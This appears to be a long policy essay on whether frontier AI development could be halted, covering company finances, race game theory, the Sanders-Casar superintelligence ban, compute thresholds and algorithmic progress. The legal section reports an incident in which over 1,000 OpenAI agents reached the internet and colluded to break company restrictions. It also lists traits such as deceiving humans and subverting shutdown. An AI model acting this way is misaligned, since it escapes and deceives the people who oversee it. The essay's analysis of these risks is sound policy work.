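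They also doubt that AI could speed up its own development very far without more chips, because research needs computing power to test ideas as well as people or AI systems to think of them. If thinking and experiments are about as hard to substitute for each other as workers and machines are in American factories, recursive self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips would stop before software became ten times more efficient. Epoch AI admits in its essay that nobody has a good estimate of how easily one can replace the other, so this is little more than a reason for doubt.

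The argument about money is convincing for the next few years, but it relies on what research was worth when people did it slowly and at high salaries. If AI made research a hundred times cheaper, the old figures would be a poor guide. They also measure economic output, and a person with a fatal illness would value a cure at far more than it adds to GDP. Erdil and Barnett also expected AI to take over a large fraction of ordinary jobs before it greatly accelerated science and technology, and that order already looks doubtful. If METR is right that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, then at least one field of research has sped up before most offices have changed much.

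If they are right about the money, demand for AI comes from every employer, which makes a permanent halt harder to sustain. But today's models may be able to do a lot of ordinary work after several years of effort to fit them into businesses. A cap on larger training runs would not prevent that. Employers would lose the automation of tasks that only better models could do, and nobody knows how much of the $66 trillion those tasks account for.

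### What companies are spending

Demand for Anthropic's AI has grown quickly. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, it would earn $68 billion a year, or about a tenth of 1% of the world's labour income.

Anthropic's costs grew too. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, mainly because it bought computing power under expensive short-term contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Discounts and lower-priced new models also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. If so, competition is already passing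 some of AI's value on to customers, as Nordhaus's research would predict.

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). These commitments make sense only if sales keep growing fast, and a law that stopped Anthropic from training better models would make them much harder to meet.

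Four larger companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are building most of the data centres. They spent more than $210 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running count of cloud companies' investment, reports that they expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts this at nearly three times the level of two years ago. The 2026 total is more than 1% of what the world's workers earn in a year, though some of it pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

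Much of this money goes to the chipmaker Nvidia. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Nvidia kept $65.3 billion, or 56% of its revenue, as profit. Its revenue overlaps with the cloud companies' spending, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

The buyers are less certain to make money. Their investors are betting that AI will be much more profitable than most innovations, or much bigger. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year on the $730 billion that the four companies are spending in 2026, or $73 billion. If AI automated 1% of the world's paid work and its makers kept the usual 2.2% of the saving, they would earn only $12 billion. To reach $73 billion, they would have to keep about 14% of the saving or automate six times as much work. They would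 need still more to replace worn-out chips.

According to Chang, many investors are still waiting for returns, and some have lost patience. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that fears about AI spending helped cause the $1 trillion fall in October. The same month, the IMF warned of growing risks from debt, including AI-related borrowing. Kurtenbach reports that an IMF official, Athanasios Vamvakidis, named an AI-related fall in stock markets as a further risk.

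Harris could think of nothing short of a disaster that would stop progress in AI. A fall in share prices is much more ordinary, and it could slow frontier AI considerably by making investors unwilling to pay for the next round of data centres. It probably wouldn't stop AI for good. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many internet companies closed but the internet kept growing. Even so, a crash could make a halt easier to achieve, since companies that had already cancelled their largest projects would lose less from a law banning such projects.

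### When other people bear the risk

A company decides whether to build a model by comparing its own gains with its own losses. Society has to count everybody's:

social gain = company's gain + gains to others − harm to others

Economists call the harm a business does to outsiders an external cost. A factory that pollutes a river imposes one on people downstream, and an AI company would impose one if its model helped criminals shut down a hospital.

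Suppose a company expects $50 billion in profit from a new model, and its customers would gain another $200 billion. The model might also cause a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. The company can lose no more than everything it owns, say $1 trillion, so it gains on average as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. The world as a whole gains on average only if the chance is below 2.5%. At 4%, building the model would leave the company $10 billion better off on average and the world $150 billion worse off.

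If the chance of catastrophe is tiny, society gains far more from AI than the company that builds it, because customers benefit too, and the danger is that companies build too little. This is true of most inventions and is a good reason not to restrict most of them. The argument for restricting AI depends on the harm being large and likely enough to outweigh those gains, which is the main point the two sides disagree about.

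AI developers would die too if AI caused human extinction, as Barnett points out, but they have no financial reason to consider the deaths of the other eight billion people. They might also accept a risk that most people would refuse, because they stand to become very rich if things go well. Lawsuits can make a company pay for smaller harms, but they cannot recover more than the company owns, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

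Job losses are another way in which a company's gain can exceed society's. If an AI system does a $70,000-a-year worker's job for $20,000, the employer saves $50,000 a year. If the worker finds another job that is just as productive, the economy gains $50,000 too, because the old job still gets done and the worker now produces something else. If the worker never works again, the economy produces no more than before and spends an extra $20,000 to run the AI system. The employer saves the same amount either way, so the saving is not a measure of society's gain.

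### The race as a game

Companies and governments also have to consider what their rivals will do. Grace's game, with its varying risk of destruction, showed how fear can change that decision. A simpler game separates the effects of trust and punishment. Two countries each choose whether to stop or build, and each receives the number of points in the table:

| | The other country stops | The other country builds |
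|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3 | 0 |
| **Build** | 4 | 1 |

If the other country stops, a country gets 4 points by building and 3 by stopping. If the other country builds, it gets 1 point by building and 0 by stopping. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 point each. Both would have preferred that they both stop and get 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who call AI a race usually have something like it in mind.

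Suppose each country realises that it would share the danger of anything it built, so that building alone is worth 2 points instead of 4. Stopping is now better if the other country stops, by 3 points to 2, but building is still better if the other builds, by 1 to 0. As in the middle range of Grace's game, two countries that trust each other can both stop, while two that don't will both build.

If a country thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will stop, stopping is worth 3*q* points on average, and building is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Stopping is better when *q* is more than one half. With the original payoffs, building is worth exactly one point more than stopping, whatever *q* is. Diplomacy alone can't solve that version, because a country would gain by building even if it were certain the other would stop.

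Penalties can. Suppose a country or company would gain 10 by cheating, in whatever units, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. The average cost of cheating is half the penalty, so the penalty must be more than 20 to deter it. In general:

penalty needed > gain from cheating ÷ chance of detection

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 100 |
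| 25% | More than 40 |
| 50% | More than 20 |
| 90% | More than about 11 |

This assumes that a cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If inspectors find the project early enough to shut it down, the cheater gains nothing, and at a 50% chance of detection any penalty above 10 is enough to deter cheating. How often inspectors would succeed depends on how well they can track chips and training runs.

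A penalty also has to be enforceable. A company worth 15 cannot pay a fine of 20, so a government might need to threaten its managers with prison. Other countries can threaten a state with sanctions, but a state that secretly built superintelligence and controlled it might be too powerful to punish. Catching such a state before it finishes therefore matters much more than the size of the penalty.

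Real countries also deal with each other year after year. If they played the original game every year, a country that cheated would gain one extra point in the first year. If its rival then stopped trusting it, both would build from then on, and the cheating country would get two points fewer each year than if both had stopped. Cheating would not be worthwhile for any government that cared much about the future. The prospect of those later losses would not deter a government that expected the first winner to win permanently.

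### American and Chinese policy

President Trump seems to see AI as a contest with a single prize. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins," and the White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. In September, Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, joined Altman and Musk in publicly supporting Amodei's proposed slowdown. AFP's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) listed the American government's reluctance, commercial competition and geopolitics among the obstacles to slowing down.

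China's government also wants more AI. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Beijing emphasises international rules more than Washington does. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to stay under human control, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these documents proposes a halt. China's interest in rules may be sincere, but China is also behind, and shared rules and technology would help it catch up.

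The United States and China have cooperated on narrower questions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the two countries now have a hotline for AI incidents. Neither measure required much sacrifice, but a halt would require each country to give up something it wants. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

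The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, according to the IMF report that Kurtenbach describes. This makes an agreement easier than it might sound, because the two governments could stop most of the world's frontier AI if they both wanted to, though they would still have to keep companies from moving elsewhere.

### Opposition at home

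Voters could change what these governments want, at least in the United States. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% said they were more excited than concerned. Local campaigns blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of American data-centre projects between late March and June 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks them. Many of these campaigners were worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and might not object to a data centre in another county.

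The AI industry and its critics both put money into the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums are large in politics but small for the industry, whose four big cloud companies now invest about $100 million every hour and a quarter.

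Companies have an advantage in the dispute over halting AI research because each has a great deal to lose from a halt, while the benefit of lower risk is spread over everyone. More voters could side with the critics, but those voters want different things. Some fear extinction, and others want to protect their jobs or keep data centres out of their towns. Casar and Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence has not become law.

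### Whether waiting makes a halt harder

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk and favours a pause as soon as possible, argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026) that governments will find it harder to stop once AI reaches human level. One reason he gives is that AI will be worth more by then, so the temptation to continue and the lobbying against a pause will be stronger. Another is that AI good enough to help with safety research will also help people build more capable AI, perhaps in a garage, where inspectors would struggle to find them. It also seems risky to him to plan to act after a technology has transformed society, because nobody knows what governments will then be able to do.

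A reader's comment on the essay adds that selling AI companies' shares to the public could affect how hard a pause would be. Anthropic published its prospectus for such a sale in October. As more pension funds and ordinary savers own these shares, a halt would cost more voters money.

Dickens also gives the best argument on the other side, that people already dislike AI and will dislike it much more if it takes their jobs. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, estimates that AI will over time improve, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of the world's jobs. She called this "a slow moving tsunami" and said some of the effect was already visible. Erdil and Barnett likewise predict waves of job losses before AI transforms science or growth, and warn against assuming that public opinion will stay the same.

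However, anger about jobs might not lead to a halt. A cap on larger training runs would not help a translator who had already lost her job to an existing model. She would have more reason to support a tax on AI, limits on its use at work or a better pension. Politicians could give her all of these while companies kept training larger models. Job losses would build the most support for a halt if people blamed each new model for the next round of dismissals.

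Growing dependence on AI may also be less of an obstacle to a halt than it seems, because most proposals would let people keep the systems they already have. A hospital that relies on an AI system to schedule its staff would fight a law that took the system away, but it could accept one that only stopped the developer from making a more capable version. The more serious obstacle is the money that companies have spent or promised in the expectation of better models, such as Anthropic's $895 billion. If those companies borrowed heavily, a halt would hurt their lenders too.

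Waiting will probably make a halt to AI research easier to agree on but harder to enforce. More people will have lost work or seen an AI system do serious damage, so governments may take the danger more seriously. But inspectors would have many more places to watch if AI became cheaper to develop and anyone could copy AI systems that can do research. A government that isn't ready for a halt could still prepare for one by discouraging companies from borrowing against models they haven't built yet.

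## Whether law can separate AI from other technology

A government that wants to stop some AI work must define that work in terms that developers can follow and courts can apply. It can define the work by a system's capabilities, by the compute used to train it, or by a combination of traits. American bills introduced since 2025 use all three methods, and the choice matters a good deal for ordinary products. Four products are useful for testing these methods: a model that predicts protein structures, a driverless car, a coding agent that writes and runs software for hours by itself, and a general chatbot that doctors use for medical research.

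### Banning what a system can do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the Act's two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and the second covers one that could work out how to destroy humanity, or strip it of power, and then do so.

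About three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had proposed a broader ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covering any system that could "match or exceed" people across a "broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the earlier wording would have outlawed a product already on sale.

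The later wording requires a system to do better than people at most tasks, but a court would still have to decide which people. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that people differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single human level. A model that beat the average adult at 90% of tasks but the best specialist at only 10% would be superintelligent by the first comparison and far from it by the second.

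*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban defined by human extinction is legally insufficient because regulation has to act before the harm occurs. It favors banning concrete steps towards the harm, as nuclear treaties do.

The Act tries to do this as well. It bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. According to the libertarian magazine Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

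- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The sponsors' earlier summary also listed subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous capability. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the listed capabilities, including inside the company that built it.

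Reason objects that this would outlaw the models that frontier companies have today. The sponsors themselves said when they introduced the bill that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The evidence supports them. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figures for August, when AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's own test for "dramatic" acceleration is that progress runs at least twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much, and that AI is the likely cause. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has already met this test.

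The objection is correct about the text, and the word "possess" makes it more serious because, unlike most proposals for a halt, this one would apply to anyone who has a copy of a capable model, such as a hospital that runs one on its own computers. Read literally, it could even cover some narrow AI. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019 after about $150 worth of training, is very good at bluffing, which is a way of deceiving humans. A sensible judge would probably exclude it, but the developer would have to rely on the judge to do so.

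Sanders and Casar had reasons for drafting the ban broadly. A press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes an incident that became known in July, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The press release also cites promises that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each made to stop or pause development if safety fell behind. The sponsors think current models are already escaping control, so they intend the ban to cover some of them. They would have the new Department of Artificial Intelligence supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that a banned model could become legal again.

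Restricting what a model can do might work for some abilities. A developer can train a model to refuse requests about weapons, though people often get round such refusals. It is much harder to see how anyone could remove the ability to do AI research from a model that programs well, because writing code to train a model uses the same skills as writing code to analyse a drug trial. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But researchers who want to use frontier models to make those breakthroughs could easily find that the models were illegal.

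The penalties make vague wording riskier. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reckless violations count as well as deliberate ones, so an engineer might commit a crime by training a model despite an obvious risk that it would have a listed trait. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a kind of crime posed a serious potential risk of injury, because people could not tell what it covered. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence would invite a similar challenge, though the list of six traits gives a court more guidance.

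Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win Republican votes. It could leave the protein model, the car and the medical chatbot untouched. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement, which the existing bill mentions once without defining. The law could forbid companies from using any AI model in their AI research, but inspectors would then have to monitor what engineers did at work.

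The British bill that Perrigo reported has the same target and grew out of the same fear, that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. Its drafters would have to be especially clear about what counts as developing a system, because Google DeepMind does much of its research in London. A ban on large training runs in Britain would barely affect that work if the company trained its models in American data centres. The drafters may not face this problem soon, since the government opposes the bill.

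### Counting operations

The American bill uses a threshold for training computation as well as a list of traits. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until the new department had its staff and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell such a system.

A developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross a line like this, but nobody can calculate in advance whether it will be superintelligent. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the line in about 29 days. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover almost every leading model since then.

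Congress has considered a higher computing threshold. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would classify a system as "advanced" if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition. Such a law would need some way to update its definition, because any fixed number gradually becomes a poor guide to capability as methods improve.

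A compute threshold does not account for what a model is for. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made this objection when he vetoed a state bill in 2024. The Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than large ones, while the bill would burden even the basic functions of a large system. President Biden had already tried to address the risk from smaller, specialised models in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The order required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

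That lower threshold would have applied to ESM3, a large protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024 and trained with about 10²⁴ operations. ESM3 is within the pause's limit, but a successor nine or ten times larger would exceed it, even if it could only design proteins. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by presuming systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations only for general-purpose models.

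According to Aguirre, a law that counts computing operations has to specify the kind of operation, because a chip's speed can vary by a factor of ten depending on how precisely it does its arithmetic. A limit on training also misses the computing that a model does later, when it works on a problem, so Aguirre would cap both training and later use.

He describes a way to enforce such limits through chips. Chips with a feature called attested training could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used to train a model. An inspector could then confirm that a very large training run had used only protein sequences, and the law could exempt it. This would separate narrow from general AI much better than counting operations does.

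### Forbidding a combination of traits

Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is how broad its scope is and how well it adapts, and intelligence is how competent it is at mental tasks. In his account, full AGI has all three at or above the level of the best humans. A system that lacks one of them can remain a tool, and he wants people to keep building powerful tools for medicine, science and education.

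Laws that define AI by a single trait might treat very different systems alike. A chess program far surpasses any human player but does only one thing. A driverless car acts by itself but can only drive. Sanders seems to be worried about a combination of intelligence and autonomy, since he told Cappelletti that he feared a machine smarter than people that "could act independently of human control", but his bill does not require both. The 2025 Act comes closer, because its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills.

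Aguirre bases his outright ban on computation rather than the three traits, because he thinks prohibited work needs the clearest possible definition. He would prohibit training above 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the pause's limit, and cap how fast a system can run. Below those limits, how strictly the law treats a developer would depend on the traits. If a system were strong in all three, its developer would face strict liability and pay for any harm it caused, however careful the developer had been. Safe harbours from that liability would reward companies for building more limited systems. This division is sensible because a judge can handle a grey area in a lawsuit far more easily than a regulator can in a ban.

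However, autonomy is easy to add to a model afterwards. In March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 appeared, a programmer released AutoGPT, free software that gave the model a goal and had it prompt itself until it finished, without changing the model itself. If the law applies to the finished product, a person who writes a few hundred lines of extra software is responsible for creating the dangerous combination, but if it applies to the model, developers are responsible for every use that somebody might find for it.

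Companies would also design products to fall just outside the definition. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004 applied to certain rifles if they had two or more features from a list that included bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed the features and sold almost the same rifles. A company could similarly make its agent ask permission once an hour, and most users would click "yes" without reading the question.

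### The four products compared

The table shows how each rule would probably treat the four products. The superintelligence column, the precursor traits column and the compute line all refer to the Sanders and Casar bill.

| | Superintelligence | Precursor traits | 10²⁵ operations | Aguirre's three traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed at present sizes | Allowed, as narrow AI |
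| Driverless car | Allowed | Probably allowed | Depends on the model behind it | Allowed, as autonomous but narrow |
| Coding agent | Arguable | Forbidden | Paused | Strict liability if it works alone |
| Chatbot for medical research | Arguable | Probably forbidden | Paused | Lighter rules while people direct it |

The protein model is the easiest case, though even here the weapons trait leaves some doubt. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes using protein-design models to rewrite toxins so that software for screening DNA orders often missed them. Designers use structure prediction to check whether a new protein is likely to fold into the intended shape. A prosecutor could argue that structure prediction therefore helps with designing a weapon, but a good deal of ordinary biochemistry also helps with that.

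A self-driving car is a narrow use of AI, but its software can be trained with a general model. Waymo explained in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it had used Google's general model Gemini to train the part of its driving system that helps the car make sense of rare events on the road. A pause on large general models might therefore deny Waymo the next version of a model it uses.

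The rules differ most on coding agents and chatbots, which often run on the same model. OpenAI, for instance, sells its models both as a chatbot and through Codex, its coding agent. In March 2025, Aguirre classed advanced coding assistants as tools because people supervised them closely. That was fair then, but an agent that does a day's work unaided is highly autonomous, and its generality comes from the model it runs on.

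A law that regulated products could ban an AI research agent and allow a medical chatbot built on the same model, but only if someone was still allowed to train that model. Anyone who stole the model could turn it back into an agent. A law that regulated models would prevent this, but it would also take away the chatbot. Medical researchers could keep a model trained before the ban if the law allowed anyone to possess it, but they could not have a better one unless developers found a way to make a model that was good at medicine and bad at AI research.

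### Whether useful tools stay narrow

If limited AI tools can meet the economy's needs, the law needs to forbid only a few unusual systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that they can. Customers pay for services, such as translating a document or designing a building, that do a particular job within a fixed time and budget. Drexler argued that many such services, some of them superhuman, could together do any task, including developing new services. He expected AI to automate AI research in this way, and saw no practical need for a single general agent with long-term goals of its own.

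Three years earlier, the independent writer Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He thought buyers would prefer agents because waiting for a person to approve each action is slow and expensive. He also thought engineers would find agents more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, what to calculate next and when to look something up learns more than one that only answers questions. Teaching a tool to make these choices improves it but also makes it more like an agent.

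If a job has 50 steps of one minute each and a person needs ten minutes to approve each step, the job takes more than nine hours instead of 50 minutes. Drexler could reply that the customer only needs to check the finished work, which brings the total to an hour. That is a good reply for a translated document, but a weaker one for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting a database.

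Gwern's prediction that buyers would want autonomous AI came true at Google's data centres. In 2016 an AI system began recommending ways to cool the buildings more cheaply, and operators decided which recommendations to follow. They found this took too much effort, so by 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly, though operators could take over at any time. Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% within nine months as the system gathered more data. But it still controlled only cooling, so it remained a bounded service of the kind Drexler had in mind.

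His argument about engineering has held up even better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Aguirre reports that on a test of doctoral-level science questions, the older GPT-4o scored 56%, o1 78% and o3 88%, while human experts averaged 70%. Developers wanted better answers and got them by training models to choose their own steps. Anthropic's AI is also doing more research with only high-level supervision, which suggests that skilled users quickly give up close control once a system is good enough.

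### General models against specialised ones

Gwern's argument is mainly about autonomy. A law could still spare most useful AI if the best systems for each job remained narrow, but the evidence on whether they will is mixed.

General models have overtaken specialised ones in some fields. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, solved four of the six problems. People had to translate the questions into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on a single problem. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of six, reading the questions in English and finishing within the 4.5 hours that students get. In medicine, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., 2023) had already found that careful prompting was enough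 for GPT-4 to beat Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 on nine sets of medical questions.

Language models are also moving into fields that have little to do with language. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well they could control a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes across ten tasks. That is too unreliable for a factory, and no physical robot was tested. Still, the result is a problem for any law that treats robotics as a separate and safer branch of AI, because it means a company can add a robot body to a chatbot much as AutoGPT added autonomy.

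Specialised models still perform best when the output is a large set of measurements instead of words or code. A language model can discuss a protein, but chemists use AlphaFold or a similar model to find its shape. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI forecasting model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, and reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate on some measures. AIFS also uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Self-driving cars also still depend on systems trained for driving, even when those systems are partly based on a general model. These are large and valuable uses of AI, and most would be legal under any of the rules in the table.

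Drexler's economy of separate services has therefore arrived in part, but general models increasingly choose and run the services. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how hard this makes it for a law to separate AI research from other work. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the system keeps the best and tries again. Each job is bounded and ends with a result that a person can check, which is close to what Drexler recommended. AlphaEvolve has found new results in geometry, and it has sped up part of the code that trains Gemini, cutting the model's training time by 1%. A law could permit the geometry and forbid the work on Gemini, but both use the same system, so an inspector would have to know which problem an engineer had given it.

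## Whether better chips and algorithms would undo a halt

A cap on training compute would have to remain effective while computing improved. Engineers would keep making cheaper chips for games, phones and weather forecasts, and researchers would keep finding methods that need fewer operations. A developer might then be able to build a forbidden system while obeying the cap or while hiding from inspectors.

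### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two kinds of progress in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations the chips actually perform, so doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as doubling the chips.

Suppose that, with today's algorithms, a dangerous system would need 1,000 times as much compute as a cap allows. Since physical compute cannot grow under the cap, algorithms would have to become 1,000 times as efficient, which takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). That would take 10 years if efficiency doubled every year, or 40 years if it doubled every four years. These rates are only illustrations, as is the 1,000-fold gap, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need.

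*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the yearly growth of effective compute into three factors: about 1.5 for cheaper computing, 2.5 for higher spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms. Together they multiply effective compute roughly tenfold a year, so without a halt a 1,000-fold gap would close in three years. A compute cap stops developers who obey it from using cheaper chips or bigger budgets to train larger models. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, those developers would close the gap in a little over six years, so a cap alone would roughly double the time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

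### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure is a common estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several measurements close to it. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months. For image recognition, it halved about every nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency improves two to six times a year.

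Other estimates are much higher or lower. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess could easily change. The highest serious estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

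In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the publicly known methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year, which is at the low end of estimates. Better data contributed a 12-fold gain over the whole period, and better model designs contributed 3.7-fold.

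| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han, small models) | 15 years |
| 3-fold (common estimate) | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 3 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI, matching existing models) | 1.7 years |

The fastest rates of algorithmic progress probably wouldn't apply during a halt, because a developer who matches an existing model can copy its methods and train on its answers, a technique called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. If a halt worked, nobody would have built the dangerous system, so there would be no model to copy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000 times over the period it covers,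 but that progress at the frontier came mainly from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute. Algorithmic improvements that all developers shared added only a factor of 7.5.

The historical rates also come from a period when the field was growing. Research and engineering staff have increased by about 23% a year, and their compute has grown much faster. A halt that moved many of those people to other jobs would slow the search for better algorithms even if the law didn't restrict research.

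### Gains that depend on large computers

A cap might slow algorithmic progress in another way, if many new algorithms work well only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and others they took from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold, so the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

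Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated an advantage of 352 times. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and the smaller improvements together multiplied it by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360 times, still short of 22,000 but much closer.

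If they are right, much of the progress credited to new ideas came from companies giving more compute to a few old ones. A cap would end that kind of progress immediately. Ho finds the argument plausible but warns that it extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven many of the gains since 2023.

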